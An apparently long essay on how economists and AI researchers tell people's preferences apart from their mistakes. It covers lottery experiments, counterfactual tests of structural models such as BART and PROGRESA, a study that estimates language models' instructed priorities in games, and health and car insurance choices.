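Participants might have valued mirrors like lotteries because they thought the mirrors *were* lotteries. Their valuations of mirrors could then reflect real attitudes to risk, and the comparison would show nothing about errors. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, report that 75% of Oprea's participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. These participants also violated dominance 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies.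 Violating dominance means preferring a plainly worse option, such as a 75% chance of $25 over a 90% chance of $25. In a revised version, Banki and colleagues conclude that participants who probably understood the task valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

*Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* (Oprea, 2025) answers that this result depends on using medians. Among people who made no comprehension errors, the median mistake on mirrors is at or near zero, but the mean still shows the fourfold pattern and loss aversion on every task. About three quarters of the mistakes are in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between lotteries and mirrors remains. Oprea adds that the comprehension questions were meant to train people, who made fewer errors as they went along, so one early error doesn't show that someone was still confused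 when the experiment began. *"Complexity" 2* (Simonsohn, 2025) defends using the median.

The means are weaker evidence than they look, because careless answers would produce the same pattern. Suppose some participants switch at a random row on a list running from $0 to $25. Their answers would average $12.50 for every lottery, which is too high for a 10% chance of $25 and too low for a 90% chance. For the eight lotteries used to measure the fourfold pattern, between 75% and 90% of random answers would err in the direction that prospect theory predicts. So the three quarters that Oprea reports could arise without any systematic misjudgment of lotteries. Banki and colleagues argue in their revision that random answers could also explain some of the correlation, since people who are careless with one set of questions are probably careless with the other.

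But random answers are errors too, and they affect the lotteries as much as the mirrors. If three quarters of the participants gave very noisy answers, probability weights fitted to the whole sample partly reflect noise. So even if the critics are right, good fit in this experiment doesn't establish a taste for risk. They have a stronger case about the careful quarter. The typical participant in that group valued mirrors correctly but still valued lotteries differently from their average payout, so the risk itself seems to matter to these people.

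Uncertainty might still matter, either because people dislike it or because it makes the problem harder. Oprea cites a 2019 bidding experiment by Martínez-Marquina and colleagues, in which people overbid 20 percentage points less often once the uncertainty was removed. In a short reply to the blog Data Colada, he also denies rejecting prospect theory. He regards it as a description of behaviour and offers evidence about what it describes. On that reading, prospect theory could still predict well whichever side is right about what the behaviour means.

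### Rules that people endorse and break

The mirrors have a right answer because everyone is assumed to prefer more money, but most choices don't have one. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let participants set their own standard. They first asked people, with money at stake, which axioms (general rules about choices) they wanted their decisions to satisfy. Under transitivity, for example, somebody who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider choices that broke a rule they had endorsed.

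Many people wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit them, which is fairly direct evidence that they regard some of their own choices as errors. In a shorter online experiment, these mistakes were correlated with response times and measures of cognition.

People may revise their answers because they feel pressure to be consistent, since someone who has just endorsed a rule may feel foolish on learning that they broke it. But they could also remove the conflict by giving up the rule, so the fact that many changed their choices instead is some evidence that they cared about the rule. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a general principle may be more embarrassing to disown than a choice between two lotteries. A better test would offer people new lotteries some weeks later, without reminding them of the axioms, and check whether their choices followed the axioms.

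Even a sincere revision is limited evidence of what someone wants. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Reversing any one of these choices makes the set consistent, but reversing the first ranks B highest, reversing the second ranks C highest, and reversing the third ranks A highest. Transitivity implies that at least one choice is a mistake, but not which one. The person's decision about which to reverse is new evidence about what they want only if we should trust their second thoughts over their first.

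*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) applies reconsideration to choices about risk. Oprea cites both studies as direct evidence that people want to follow the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, but fail to because lotteries are hard to evaluate. If so, people's first choices in such experiments are a poor guide to how much risk they want. The worry about pressure applies to any study in which people are shown a conflict and asked to reconsider.

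### Noise and differences between people

Researchers often have only a few choices from each person, so they pool the answers, which can make differences in taste look like errors. *Is Complexity the Problem* (Si, 2026) gives an example from a snack experiment. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. For a single person whose choices depend only on differences in utility, the last figure should be at least 84%, because KitKat and fruit snacks are the furthest apart. One explanation is that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, so people make more mistakes. But people with different tastes who make no mistakes could also produce these figures.

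| Ranking, best to worst | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 58% |
| Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Si tested the two explanations on the snack data and on judgements of how similar images look. In both cases, differences between people were enough to explain the pattern, and explained it better than hard comparisons did. But differences between people can't explain every pattern. If each person has a fixed ranking, and 90% choose A over B and 90% choose B over C, then at least 80% must choose A over C. If only 60% do, something besides differences between people must be affecting the choices.

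A similar problem affects one of the best-known findings about unstable preferences. Suppose a person chooses $14 for sure over an even chance of $30, but says that the lottery is worth $16. Their choice suggests that they prefer the sure amount, but their valuation suggests the opposite. Since the early 1970s, experiments have usually found that people look more cautious when they choose than when they state a value. Some psychologists concluded that people have no stable preferences and construct them as they answer. If that were right, a model would often have no underlying preference to recover.

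O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, ask how much disagreement between choices and valuations could arise from stable preferences measured with noise. They assume that noise doesn't reverse a person's majority answer, so somebody who prefers the safe option will favour it more than half the time in both choices and valuations, though not equally often.

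This allows large gaps between choices and valuations. Suppose 60% of people prefer the safe option, and favour it 90% of the time when choosing but only 55% of the time when stating values. The other 40% prefer the risky option, and favour the safe one 45% of the time when choosing and 10% of the time when stating values. Overall, people favour the safe option in 72% of choices but only 37% of valuations, although nobody's preferences have changed.

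O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this reasoning to 323 earlier experiments and to 424 newer ones that measured both choices and valuations in the same people. In 70–80% of them, people looked more cautious when choosing than when giving valuations, as the earlier literature would predict. Yet under the strictest of their assumptions about noise and differences between people, only 45% of the earlier experiments and 23% of the newer ones had results that stable preferences could not produce. After allowing for sampling error, these figures fell to 20% and 12%.

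This doesn't show that preferences were stable in the other experiments. Even under the strictest assumptions, half of all possible combinations of the two percentages are consistent with stable preferences, so the test can miss a real difference. O'Donoghue and colleagues recognise this, and ran a more powerful test that linked each person's choices to their own valuations. It assumes that tastes and noise are independent and both normally distributed. They rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 groups of data. Either the preferences differed between the two methods or the assumptions about noise were wrong, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

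The remaining differences didn't fit the usual account. In about half of the groups, people looked more cautious when choosing, and in the other half, when stating values. Choices tended to be more cautious when the alternative to a sure amount was a lottery with two outcomes, and valuations tended to be more cautious when it had three. This pattern would be odd if it came from a taste for risk, and is easier to understand if the form of the question affects the errors people make. Oprea's experiments give some support to that view. Replacing the price lists with another standard way of eliciting values changed the answers about four times as much as removing the risk did, and the answers changed in nearly the same way for lotteries and mirrors.

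### How observers explain other people's choices

People often separate errors from tastes. If a friend on a diet eats a doughnut, we may attribute it to temptation and still believe that they want to lose weight. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that makes such inferences and compared its inferences with those of human observers.

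The model jointly infers an agent's preferences and beliefs, how noisy its choices are and how steeply it discounts the future. It includes two kinds of hyperbolic discounter. A *naive* agent expects to keep its present priorities, while a *sophisticated* one foresees that they will change and plans ahead to avoid temptation.

For example, suppose a doughnut is worth 6 on arrival and −4 one step later, while a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 2 on arrival and 3 one step later. The doughnut shop is three steps away, on the way to the café, which is five steps away. If the agent divides the value of anything t steps away by 1 + t, the doughnut is worth 6/4 − 4/5 = 0.70 at the start and the café 2/6 + 3/7 = 0.76, so a naive agent sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 − 4/2 = 4 and the café, now two steps away, only 2/3 + 3/4 = 1.42, so the agent goes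 in. A sophisticated agent would foresee this and might take a longer route that avoids the shop.

Evans and colleagues showed people routes like these on a simple map. In the first experiment, 120 participants first saw the agent go to the café twice, and they knew it had accurate information about the restaurants. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation when the agent then ended up at the doughnut shop, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation when it took the long way round.

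In a second experiment, participants didn't know what the agent liked or believed, and wrote their own explanations of its route. Some suggested that it hadn't known about a closer doughnut shop, or that it had been heading for a noodle shop without realising it was closed. The three leading types of explanation were the same for the model and the participants, with false beliefs and plain preferences ahead of temptation. Observers therefore explained the same route very differently depending on what they already knew about the agent.

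In the third experiment, participants judged the agent's preferences directly. The agent went to a doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by the long route. A model that assumes the agent's priorities stay fixed infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that the agent prefers the café, and 54% of the 50 participants agreed. This match is weaker support for the model than it looks, because the 54% had a margin of error of 7 points and participants may have been evenly split. The two figures also measure different things, since 54% is a share of people and 59% is the model's confidence in an answer.

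More importantly, the agent was a figure on a map, with no preferences of its own to check the answers against. Agreement with observers shows that the model explains behaviour much as people do, but people can be wrong about each other. Evans and colleagues say that finding a standard other than human judgement is a priority. Here, observers may have inferred that the agent preferred the café partly because they think vegetables are healthier than doughnuts. Swapping the restaurants' labels would show how much of the inference came from the agent's route and how much from the observers' opinions about food.

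## Testing a model by changing the situation

Swapping the restaurants' labels would be a counterfactual test, like reversing the order of the options on a screen. Oprea's mirrors are another, since they remove the risk from a lottery but keep the arithmetic. If two models make the same predictions for the old situations, a held-out test can't separate them, however many choices it has. A changed situation can separate them with only a few choices, provided their predictions for it differ. In the display-order example, the position model predicts 14% for A after the swap, while the other model predicts 70%. If the position model is right, ten choices from the swapped screen will typically favour it by about a thousand to one.

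The test assumes that changing the situation does not also change the person. A shop that halves the price of a wine to see how much customers care about price may also persuade them that the wine is bad. If sales don't rise, the shop's estimate of their tastes may be wrong, or the discount may have changed their beliefs about the wine.

Steinhardt proposes turning such tests into a standard. A parameter in a misspecified model may have no "true" value, so he would call a value good if it leads to accurate predictions in many counterfactual situations. He applies the same standard to hidden quantities such as utilities. Any feature of a utility function that would change someone's behavior in at least one of those situations then has to match reality. But he admits that "we typically won't observe the counterfactuals", which leaves it unclear how to train a model to meet the standard.

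A partial substitute is to describe the new situation to people and ask what they would do. McFadden wrote in Access Magazine that well-structured hypothetical choices have greatly improved forecasts of demand for new products. But a hypothetical answer has no consequences for the respondent, so a forecast made before a real change is a more convincing test.

### Forecasts made before the change

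McFadden looked for such a test in 1971. The standard tool then, the gravity model, estimated the traffic between two zones from their sizes and the travel time between them, and it could not predict the effect of a new rail line. He chose the BART system, which was under construction. His team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973, and interviewed people from the second survey again in 1975, when the trains were running.

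Their forecast of 6.3% of work trips, against an actual 6.2%, looks even better when compared with other rail forecasts. Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit* describes Don Pickrell's 1989 review of the ten federally funded American rail projects then in operation, which found that forecast ridership exceeded actual ridership by 65% on average.

But the team's overestimate of walking probably raised its forecast of BART ridership, while its overestimate of bus use probably lowered it. Errors that cancel don't show up in a single total. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team expects 4% of commuters to walk to the station and 2.3% to arrive by car or bus, when the true figures are 2% and 4.2%. The totals are 6.3% and 6.2%, so the model would look accurate to someone counting passengers on the trains, although a count of cars at the station would show the error.

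An experiment in Mexico allowed a more detailed test. PROGRESA, an anti-poverty programme that began in 1997, paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. The payments, including some other aid, averaged about $55 a month, roughly a quarter of family income. Officials randomly assigned 320 villages to receive the programme and 186 to serve as controls.

Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, modelled how parents decide whether to have another child and whether each child goes to school, works or stays at home. They fitted the model to families who had received no subsidy, in the control villages and in the treated villages before payments began. Then they predicted school attendance in the treated villages in 1998. They considered this a better test than fit to the original sample because researchers often revise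 a model until it fits that sample.

None of the families used to fit the model had ever received money for sending a child to school. The model could still predict the effect of a subsidy because children's wages varied, and a lost wage is part of the price of schooling. Suppose a family earns 1,000 pesos a month without the child's work, the child could earn 300, and the subsidy is 200. The family has 1,200 pesos if the child goes to school and 1,300 if the child works. An unsubsidised family that earns 1,200, with a child who could earn 100, faces the same choice. The second family's behaviour indicates what the first would do with a subsidy, as long as parents treat a peso of subsidy like any other peso. Todd and Wolpin could not relax this assumption without data from subsidised families.

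For children aged 12 to 15, the model predicted attendance to within one percentage point. It predicted 74.9% for girls and 77.1% for boys, and the actual rates were 74.4% and 76.3%. Its predictions were 7 to 8 points too high for children who had finished sixth grade but were behind in school, although the experiment gives only a rough estimate for that group. The published article, Wolpin and Todd (2006), reports that the predicted effects track the experimental results.

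Comparing predicted and actual attendance levels overstates how good the model is, because most of these children would have been at school anyway. A harder test is whether the model predicts the *change* that the subsidy caused. For girls in the treated villages, it predicted a rise of 10.1 points, and the experimental estimates ranged from 7.9 to 10.3. It predicted a similar rise for boys, but the experimental estimates for boys were smaller and mostly not statistically different from zero. The model therefore predicted boys' attendance accurately but probably overestimated the subsidy's effect on it.

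Even the result for girls is less impressive than it seems. Todd and Wolpin calculated the predicted rise by subtracting *actual* attendance without the subsidy from *predicted* attendance with it. The model tended to underpredict attendance without the subsidy by a few points, so the subsidy's effect within the model was probably larger than 10.1 points.

They also describe two earlier tests. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992) used data from a single firm to forecast how older workers would respond to a bonus for retiring. A model of forward-looking workers did better than a purely statistical one. Keane and Wolpin (1997) forecast young men's later occupations. Their model of forward-looking choice did better than a statistical model for white-collar jobs but worse for blue-collar jobs, and a model in which the men ignored the future gave forecasts that weren't credible. These results suggest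 that modelling people's goals often helps with forecasting, though not always.

Such tests are weaker evidence that the estimated goals are correct. The Mexican model includes three types of household that value schooling differently. Parents who care little about schooling and parents who underestimate how much it would raise their child's earnings could respond to a subsidy in the same way, and the model would assign both a low value for schooling. The difference between them doesn't affect a forecast of attendance, but it matters to a government deciding whether to pay parents or tell them what graduates earn. Telling parents in some villages what graduates earn would help to separate the two explanations.

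### Which changes a model can predict

When today's choice affects tomorrow's options, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, as shown in the proofs about reward shaping. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) work out which counterfactuals are still *identified*, meaning that every reward function that fits the data implies the same behaviour in them.

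Nora and Omar, the two gym-goers, illustrate the difference. Nora's rewards are all 0, while Omar's include a penalty of 9 for joining that his later rewards exactly offset, so both switch half the time. The table shows how likely each is to apply in a month when they aren't a member, after each of three changes.

| Change at the gym | Nora applies | Omar applies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
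| A bonus worth 2 for joining | 74% | 74% |
| The cost of joining falls by half | 50% | 92% |
| The gym turns away half of all applicants | 50% | 2% |

The bonus adds the same amount to both people's rewards, so their rewards still differ only by a shaping term and they still behave alike. Halving the cost is worth 4.5 to Omar but nothing to Nora, who has no cost. An observer who doesn't know which of them is at the gym can therefore predict the effect of the bonus but not of halving the cost.

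Earlier studies showed that adding a known amount to the rewards gives an identified counterfactual, and that changing the consequences of actions generally doesn't. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that removing an option also gives an identified counterfactual. Giving one group of people another group's rewards gives one only in special cases. Other changes to the rewards give identified counterfactuals only under conditions that a researcher has to check in the data. Assuming a particular formula for the rewards can make more changes predictable, if the formula is right.

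One example is a simulated market that firms enter and leave. To estimate the model, a researcher has to fix the value of one of three quantities, usually at zero: the cost of entering, the running costs, or the scrap value that a firm gets on leaving. If the researcher wrongly sets running costs to zero, staying in business looks too profitable. The estimated entry cost and scrap value then have to be too high to match the observed behaviour. The model still fits perfectly, but it overestimates the effect of a subsidy that pays a percentage of the entry cost. If the researcher sets the scrap value to zero instead, the estimated entry cost can even be negative. Cutting a negative cost by a percentage makes entry less attractive, so the predicted effect of the subsidy can have the wrong sign.

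Their second application uses data on American farmland. Scott (2013) had modelled whether owners plant crops, and had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero because there was little guidance on what they should be. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added data on land resale prices, which they treated as a measure of what the land is worth to its owner, and rejected the assumption that those costs were zero. The old and new versions of the model predict the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predict responses in opposite directions to a higher cost of replanting, which resembles a fertiliser tax.

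If all the rewards that fit the data predict the same response to a change, a researcher can predict that response without knowing the true rewards, but observing it can't show whether the researcher chose the wrong ones. For example, if crop returns rose permanently and owners responded as predicted, the result would support both versions of the farm model equally. A fertiliser tax would be a useful test because the two versions predict different responses to it.

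A model that correctly predicts behaviour after a change can still give a wrong estimate of how much better or worse off people are. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that identifying the behaviour is necessary for identifying this effect on welfare, but not sufficient. Suppose a diner values meat at 3 and fish at 2, and a better cook doubles both values. The gap grows from 1 to 2, and the new gap determines how often the diner will order each dish. Values of 103 and 102 would fit the original orders equally well and predict the same new orders, because doubling them also gives a gap of 2. But the diner gains about 3 from the better cook under the first pair of values and about 103 under the second.

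Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues are more cautious in a later paper, *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They find that only a narrow set of counterfactuals has a unique prediction, and they study how much can still be learned from the data about the others.

There is no outcome to compare with the predictions of Gillingham and colleagues' Danish car-tax model, and the tax has hardly varied in the past. Rawat and Rust describe using such models as "crash testing" a policy by computer before anybody enacts it. Unlike a real crash test, which can surprise the manufacturer, the simulation relies on the model's own assumptions about buyers, so it can show what those assumptions imply but not whether they are true.

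Past variation in car and petrol prices might allow a test of parts of the Danish model, much as children's wages stood in for the subsidy in Mexico. But a large tax cut would also change second-hand prices, and so what owners expect to get for their cars later. It would therefore partly change the consequences of buying a car, and responses to that kind of change generally aren't identified without further assumptions. The predicted gains for most citizens may well be right, but the evidence for them comes mostly from behaviour under one tax regime.

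### Moving a model from one game to another

Language models are much easier to test in new situations than car buyers, because a researcher can run the same model through thousands of them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* does this with three models, Gemma, Muse and Qwen. The researchers wrote 24 profiles that instruct a model how much to value its own earnings, its partner's earnings, equality and the environment. Each model then played three games with a scripted partner whose rule it knew:

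- In the public goods game, a contributed token returns less than a token to the contributor but more than a token to the two players together.
- In the collective-risk game, both players may lose money if their joint contributions fall below a threshold.
- In the resource game, both draw on a shared stock that collapses if they take too much.

The researchers used the choices in each game to estimate the weights on the four priorities together with five features of the decision process: how precise the choices were, how much later rounds were discounted, how often the model looked only one round ahead, how strongly it tended to repeat its last action, and how often it lapsed at random.

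The estimated weights correlated fairly well with the instructions (0.87 to 0.92 in the three games), but the estimates for individual profiles were less reliable. When the instructions were to value only the environment, the average estimated weight on the environment was 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the collective-risk game, but only 0.42 in the resource game. Restraint in the resource game can both protect the stock and raise the player's own earnings, so it may be hard to tell from the choices which of the two the player values.

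In the transfer test, the researchers used a model fitted in one game to predict choices in another without refitting it. In most comparisons, the model predicted the actual choice at least as often as a benchmark agent that acted optimally on the instructed priorities. It also assigned the actual choices a higher likelihood than the benchmark did in every comparison.

Estimates from standard questionnaires transferred less well to the games. The researchers used fifteen sets of choices, ten of them established instruments from economics and psychology, in which the respondent divides money or pays for an environmental benefit. Without a profile, the language models' answers implied roughly equal weight on their own and the other player's money, and a high weight on the environment. In the games, their choices implied almost no weight on the other player's money relative to their own. The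 researchers also used the questionnaire estimates to predict choices in the last round of each game, when there are no future rounds to plan for. For all three models in all three games, the actual choices earned the model more than predicted. A questionnaire can thus give a consistent picture of a language model's priorities but poorly predict its behaviour when those priorities conflict.

The joint model's better transfer between games is evidence that it captured something stable, but several features of the test make it hard to attribute the improvement to the preferences it inferred. One is that the benchmark agent almost never deviates from its best action, so a single unexpected choice gives it a very low likelihood. Nearly any model that allows for errors would beat it on likelihood, as the paper largely acknowledges. The joint model's advantage was smaller and less consistent when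 the comparison was how often each model predicted the actual choice, which doesn't have this problem.

The researchers carried over the preference weights and the decision features together. Players may contribute little because they put little weight on their partner's earnings or because they fail to look ahead. If the joint model attributes low contributions to the wrong cause in one game, it may repeat the error in the next and still predict well. A tendency to repeat the last action could also carry over without revealing anything about players' priorities. A more informative test would combine the *instructed* priorities with decision features estimated in the other game. If that predicted equally well, the estimated preferences would not have improved the transferred predictions. The researchers made a similar comparison within single games by holding the priorities at the instructed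 values and refitting the decision features. In that comparison, the estimated preferences did improve the predictions.

The preference weights provide better evidence. Estimates from separate games generally correlated with each other about as strongly as they did with the instructions, and sometimes more strongly. This would be surprising if the estimates were just by-products of each game's rules. But the same error could still affect all three games, and the paper acknowledges that joint estimation doesn't uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. The instructions can't show whether the estimates are correct either, because a language model may not have followed them.

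### The smoker who passes every test

More varied situations could in principle improve all of these tests, but Steinhardt and Evans give an example where more variety would not be enough. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone. He may be in denial about the damage to his health, or believe he would start again whatever happened. Steinhardt and Evans think an assistant should not offer him cigarettes at random moments, because his willingness to smoke in many situations doesn't mean he values smoking.

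The theory that Bob values smoking predicts that he will smoke after a price rise, a change of job or the treatment becoming available. The theory that he is addicted and would rather not smoke can make the same predictions, so if he smokes in all these cases, his behavior fits both theories. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard inverse reinforcement learning would not find a person's true values even with an infinite series of random counterfactual situations. Steinhardt's earlier proposal doesn't avoid this problem, because it only requires a utility function to be right where it affects what somebody does.

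Even a very different situation may not settle whether Bob values smoking. Suppose he spends a month without cravings and then turns down a cigarette. This contradicts the simple theory that he values smoking, but someone can amend the theory to say that he values smoking only when he has cravings, just as people value food when they are hungry and not after a large dinner. The amended theory fits all of his choices. Nobody thinks that hungry people are mistaken to want lunch, so the disagreement is now about whether a craving for nicotine is like hunger. Observing more of Bob's choices won't resolve it, because both sides already agree on what he does with and without the craving.

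The best reply is that some situations deserve more weight than others. Steinhardt and Evans describe the view that people's decisions reflect their values better when they put more effort into them, by taking time, consulting experts or trying out the options. On this view, the choice that matters is the one Bob would make if he were informed, rested and had thought it over. Predicting that choice would be enough to learn what he wants. It would also be an ordinary forecasting problem, because researchers could test the forecast by informing some smokers, giving them time and seeing what they choose.

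The reply makes counterfactual tests useful again, but it adds an assumption that the tests can't check. Let c be the conditions in which Bob decides, and π_c his choice probabilities in those conditions. A counterfactual test scores a model's predictions of π_c for as many values of c as a researcher can arrange. The added assumption is that Bob wants what he would choose under one particular value, c*. A model could predict π_c perfectly for every c without containing any information about which one is c*.

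Suppose Bob smokes on 90% of evenings with friends but only 20% of mornings alone after a good night's sleep. One analyst takes the morning as c* and treats most of the evening cigarettes as mistakes. Another takes the evening as c* and thinks that Bob, when alone, worries too much about his health to enjoy himself. Both can predict the two percentages exactly. Each has chosen an error model, the first by assuming that tiredness or company distorts Bob's choices and the second by assuming that solitude does.

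Some of these assumptions are much easier to defend than others. If Bob smokes because he believes that filters remove everything harmful, researchers can show that he is wrong by studying filters, and few people would object to relying on what he chooses once he knows. Assumptions about reflection and experience are harder to defend. A month without cigarettes might reveal a preference that Bob's cravings had hidden, or it might give him a new one. Asking him which of his choices to trust doesn't resolve this, because his answer is another choice and may differ between morning and evening.

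## Insurance choices: risk aversion, inertia or misunderstanding

Many people pay more for a generous health plan than they can expect to get back from it. Some are cautious, some haven't looked at the alternatives for years, and some have misunderstood the cheaper plan, but their purchases look much the same. An employer thinking of withdrawing the generous plan needs to know which explanation is right, because cautious employees would lose protection they value, while misinformed ones might be better off.

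### From a plan choice to a taste for safety

Handel and Kolstad (2013), in *Health Insurance for "Humans"*, studied an American firm with about 55,000 employees, whose two main health plans covered the same doctors and treatments. The generous plan charged no premium and paid nearly every bill. The high-deductible plan put $3,750 a year into a family's tax-free savings account, but the family paid the first $3,750 of its medical bills (the *deductible*) and 10% of the rest, up to a total of $6,250. Compared with the generous plan, the high-deductible plan therefore left a family $3,750 better off if it needed no care and $2,500 worse off if it had very large bills.

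To estimate how much people dislike risk, Handel and Kolstad first predicted the range of bills each family faced from its past diagnoses, prescriptions and spending. They then assumed that each family picked the plan with the higher expected utility, and searched for the level of risk aversion that best fitted the choices. Their utility function is

u(x) = −(1/γ) e^(−γx)

where x is the money the family has left and a higher γ means more dislike of risk. Because γ is hard to interpret, they translate it into a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $X, where X is the loss at which the person would be indifferent between tossing and not tossing. Somebody who doesn't mind risk has an X of 1,000, and more cautious people have a lower X.

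Suppose a family is equally likely to need no care or a great deal of it. The high-deductible plan is then worth $625 more on average, so a family that takes the generous plan must have an X of about $884 or less. Now suppose the family wrongly believes that the generous plan has better doctors, and would pay $500 for them. X could then be as high as $975. If the family would pay more than $625, it would take the generous plan even if it were indifferent to risk. An analyst who leaves out this belief, or any other reason for taking the generous plan, will overestimate the family's risk aversion. Leaving out a reason for taking the high-deductible plan will lead the analyst to underestimate it.

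Only 11% of employees chose the high-deductible plan in 2011. Handel and Kolstad calculate that 60% would have been better off with it if they had also put half of the extra amount that tax rules allowed into the linked health savings account. The figure is 35% with no extra contributions and 73% with the maximum. When the model used risk aversion as the main explanation for these choices, it implied that the average employee would only just accept an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing $367. About half of the employees earned at least $125,000 a year, so such strong caution over a few thousand dollars is hard to believe.

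### Deductibles that the buyer never considered

Car insurance is simpler than health insurance. As *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) explains, a collision policy is essentially a deductible and a premium, and state regulators require insurers to charge the rates they have filed. Doctors and paperwork don't affect the choice, so their influence can't be mistaken for risk aversion, but buyers may still overlook some of the options.

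*Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle, 2019) reports that the average collision premium was $243 with a $250 deductible and $285 with a $200 deductible. The lower deductible costs $42 more a year and saves $50 per claim. Yet 12.9% of buyers chose it, slightly more than the 12.2% who chose $250.

Suppose a driver facing these average prices has a 10% chance of making one claim in a year. Under the same utility function, preferring the $200 deductible to the $250 one implies an X of at most $40, so this driver would refuse a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $41. But if the driver never noticed the $250 option and only compared $200 with $500, X could be as high as $165. An adviser who accepts the first estimate will leave the driver with the $200 deductible. If the second estimate is right, the driver may well be better off with the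 $250 deductible, which costs $37 less on average after allowing for claims.

Models of *limited consideration* allow for overlooked options by writing the probability of choosing option j as

P(j) = Σ Q(C) P(j | C)

Here C is a set of options, Q(C) is the probability that the buyer considers exactly that set, and P(j | C) is the probability that j is the best option in it. The usual model assumes that every buyer considers the whole menu. Without that assumption, an option can sell poorly because buyers dislike it or because few of them consider it. The analyst can't tell which from sales alone, and so has to assume something about how buyers come to consider an option.

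Seeing the same person make several choices removes some of the ambiguity, but not all of it. In Barseghyan and colleagues' data, buyers' deductibles for collision and comprehensive cover (two parts of car insurance) correlate at 0.61, and each correlates at about 0.36 with the deductible on their home insurance. A stable preference for safety could produce this pattern, but so could a habit of looking only at low deductibles.

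### The price of staying put

Employees who do nothing usually keep last year's plan. Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, used a major change in the insurance offered at a large firm to measure this inertia and found it substantial. His model estimated inertia together with risk preferences and health risk.

Handel and Kolstad estimated inertia in dollars by comparing existing employees at the firm they studied with 2,339 new ones, who had no old plan to stay in. Assuming that the two groups had the same preferences after adjusting for differences such as age and income, they found that existing employees behaved as if changing plans cost them $2,396 on average. Including inertia in the model raised the average X from $367 to $813, which means that much of the apparent risk aversion had come from employees staying in their old plans.

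The $2,396 is the switching cost that would make the model fit the choices, and families that switch wouldn't necessarily incur it. A family that could save $1,000 a year by switching might stay in its plan for any of three reasons. If it hasn't noticed the saving, an employer that moves it to the other plan makes it $1,000 better off in the first year. If moving causes $2,396 worth of trouble, the family is $1,396 worse off after one year and comes out ahead only in the third. If the trouble lies in comparing the plans, an adviser who does the comparison can spare the family most of it. At this firm, switching plans didn't mean changing doctors, so a real cost of $2,396 is hard to believe, though some of it may be real.

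Even if inertia is entirely a mistake, correcting it can do harm through prices. When people choose more carefully, the healthy tend to leave the generous plan and the sick tend to stay. The plan's premium then has to rise, which drives out more of the healthy, a process economists call adverse selection. Handel estimated that nudging people out of inertia would improve their individual choices but worsen adverse selection so much that welfare would fall overall. Handel, Kolstad and Spinnewijn (2015), in *Information Frictions and Adverse Selection*, reached a similar result for policies that reduce misinformation. In their setting, these policies made the market unravel almost completely, though payments that compensate plans for sicker members prevented much of the damage.

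### Asking employees what they knew

Handel and Kolstad had survey data as well as the record of choices. In early 2012, a few months after employees had picked their plans, the insurer sent a survey to 4,500 of them, and 1,661 replied. The researchers linked each person's answers to their plan choice and medical claims, and weighted the responses to match the workforce.

Only about 35% knew that the two plans covered the same doctors. Of these, 23% had taken the high-deductible plan, compared with 6% of those who thought the generous plan covered more doctors. Roughly equal shares of both groups would have gained from the high-deductible plan. Among people in the generous plan, 29% expected the paperwork for the high-deductible plan to take more than 20 hours a year, compared with only 6–8% of people in the high-deductible plan.

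Handel and Kolstad added these answers to the model. People who believed that the generous plan covered more doctors valued the high-deductible plan about $2,360 less. For people who strongly disliked paperwork, each hour of it they expected lowered the plan's value by $139. The average X rose again, to $920. The table also gives the loss, not counting paperwork, that each version of the model predicts for people in the generous plan if the firm withdraws it.

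| What the model includes | Average X | Predicted loss per person | Part due to bearing more risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion and health | $367 | $1,237 | $511 |
| The same, plus inertia | $813 | $874 | $148 |
| The same, plus knowledge and paperwork | $920 | $788 | $62 |
| Health only, with no dislike of risk | $1,000 | $726 | $0 |

Handel and Kolstad emphasise that the loss from risk more than doubles, from $62 to $148, when the model omits what employees knew. But the total loss changes by only about a tenth, because most of it is money that these people would lose whatever their attitude to risk, $726 on average.

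The change could still affect the decision whether to withdraw the generous plan. Withdrawing it makes patients pay more of their own bills, so they use less care. Handel and Kolstad calculated how responsive to price patients would have to be for the savings to outweigh the losses. The required price elasticity is 0.197 without the survey answers and 0.178 with them. A well-known RAND Corporation experiment found an elasticity of about 0.18, so the savings outweigh the losses only when the survey answers are included. But this calculation treats all the care that patients give up as worthless. If they value it at what they would have had to pay, the required elasticities rise to 0.286 and 0.258, and the losses outweigh the savings with or without the survey.

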